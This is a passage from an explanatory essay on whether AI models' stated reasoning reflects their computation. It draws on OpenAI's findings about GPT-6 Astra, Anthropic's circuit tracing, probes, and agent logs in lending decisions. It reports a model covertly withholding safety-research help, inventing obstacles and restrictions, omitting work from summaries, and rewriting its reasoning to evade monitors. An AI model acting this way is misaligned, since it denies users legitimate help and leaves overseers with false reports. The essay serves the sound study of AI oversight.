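| All runs | 6 |
| No open refusals | 5 |
| Also no stated decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also no expression of ethical doubt, however brief | 0.75 |

So the reasoning usually contained a clue to the poor work but didn't state the decision behind it. A reader who searched only for a statement such as "I will leave this out" would have missed nearly all of the poor work. The last row doesn't prove that the doubts caused the gap, since removing those runs may also have removed the tasks that differed most between the two versions.

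Some individual cases were clearer. In one, Astra noticed that repairing some code would help an experiment in training a model to evade monitoring, and it withheld the repair without telling the researcher. In another, it left out part of a data export and decided not to mention this in its summary. In employees' everyday use, OpenAI found explicit decisions to withhold help without saying so in 0.25% of requests for safety work and 0.11% of requests for capabilities work. Given the results of the controlled test, OpenAI treats 0.25% as a possible lower bound.

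OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically obstructing safety research, and thinks excessive caution is the simplest hypothesis. Consistent with this, telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger. But the reports are untrue even if the motive was harmless. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. The person who delegated the work could then argue with the refusal or work around it. If the model invents an obstacle instead, they will try to fix a problem they don't have, and may conclude that a sound idea doesn't work.

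OpenAI reported that its next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work (Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

### Reasoning that a model can rewrite

Written reasoning is also weaker evidence if a model can reword it at will without changing its answer. OpenAI measured this by instructing models to alter their reasoning in different ways. For reasoning of moderate length, GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* (2026). Cheng adds that Gemini models tend to have more control over their written reasoning than OpenAI's models.

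A model that can rewrite its reasoning on request may not do so unasked. In its September 2026 safety overview of Astra, OpenAI said that its evidence of evasion came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring. The difficulty of the task also matters. Mowshowitz reports that Gemini 4 Argon can often get past monitors of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but does worse on hard tasks as a result. This makes sense if models need written steps to solve hard problems but not easy ones. Reading a loan form is probably one of the easier tasks, so a model might be able to hide its reasoning from monitors there without doing the task worse.

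Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects that monitoring written reasoning could become harder, even without changes to how the company builds its models. He also said that there are ways to strengthen this monitoring and that doing so is a core aim of OpenAI's research.

### Tracing the computation

Researchers can examine the numbers a model computes while producing an answer instead of relying on the model's own explanation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a substitute for parts of the model out of "features", which are patterns of activity that people can often interpret, such as one representing "a number near 60". They drew a graph of how features influenced one another on a particular prompt. To check the graph, they suppressed or boosted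 features in the original model and observed whether its output changed as the graph implied.

When the model added 36 and 59, two sets of features worked in parallel. One estimated the sum. The other worked out the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

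The schoolbook method justifies the answer 95, but this model reached it another way. The model probably learned to describe addition from texts in which people explain their sums, and learned to add separately. Nothing in its training required its description to match its computation. Similarly, a lending model trained on thousands of refusal letters could produce a standard one about debt and income, even if its decision had relied on something else.

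The same study found a case in which the model's written reasoning worked backwards from a suggested answer. The researchers asked for a calculation that involved the cosine of a large number, which the model couldn't compute internally, and said that they had got 4. The model wrote down a value for the cosine and multiplied it by 5 to reach 4. The graph showed that it had used the suggested answer to choose that value, although the written steps looked like an ordinary calculation.

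This is the most direct check on a model's account, but it seldom succeeds. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, the graphs showed only part of the computation, and a person needed hours to understand one for a prompt of a few dozen words, which is far shorter than a mortgage file of many pages.

Developers can also monitor a model's internal activity for a known pattern, which takes fewer resources. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise from the model's internal numbers whether, say, a request concerns weapons. Google lists probes among the safeguards that run while its models are in use, and OpenAI is investigating monitoring internal activity as an addition to reading the model's reasoning. A probe can raise an alarm without relying on anything the model writes. But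 it detects only what it was trained to detect, and a pattern can be active without affecting the output.

OpenAI's inquiry into Astra gives an idea of how much a developer can learn about why a model acted, as of late 2026. The company had the model's weights, training data and written reasoning. It found that the gap between safety tasks and other tasks grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good outputs. In certain tests, one automated grader from that stage tended to favour covert withholding over both open refusal and full compliance. OpenAI also identified a dataset that made models more likely to invent restrictions on what they were allowed to do. When it subtracted the weight changes associated with that dataset from Astra, the gap disappeared.

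Even so, OpenAI couldn't establish the cause. Training on the dataset didn't account for the behaviour by itself, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the grader was responsible. They found a way to remove the behaviour but couldn't explain it, even with a developer's access to its own model, which few organisations will ever match.

### Explaining what an agent did

Suppose the bank hands its lending decisions to a language-model agent that reads each applicant's documents, looks up her records and writes the refusal. The agent's actions are the easiest thing to establish, because the software around the model can record every file it opens and every search it runs without relying on the model's own report. If the agent claims that it couldn't open her bank statement, an officer can check the log. Such checks would expose many invented obstacles, though the log doesn't show how the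 agent interpreted the documents it read.

The bank can rerun the case with different facts to find out what would have changed the result. A language model may answer differently each time, so one rerun proves little. If the agent refuses her in 90 of 100 runs with an income of £30,000, but in only 10 of 100 with £45,000, then her income mattered. The officer can truthfully tell her so, which may be enough under the CJEU's ruling. The bank can also change her name or postcode to look for discrimination that would not appear in any written reason. It has to keep the exact version of the model and everything the model was given, or the reruns will test a different system.

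The agent's written reasons are mainly useful for suggesting what to test. If it cites her debts but still refuses her when they are removed from her file, they probably weren't needed for the refusal, and something else in the file may have been enough by itself. If the refusals stop, the debts did matter, but the agent may have left out something else that mattered as much. The experiments with hints suggest that such omissions are common, and testing the stated reasons can't reveal them.

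For now, the bank can give her a checked account of what the agent did and which changes would have led to a different answer. It can't vouch for a full account of why the agent weighed her circumstances as it did. If she is owed that explanation, the bank could have the agent gather and summarise the documents, then leave the decision to a loan officer or to a model simple enough for people to follow.
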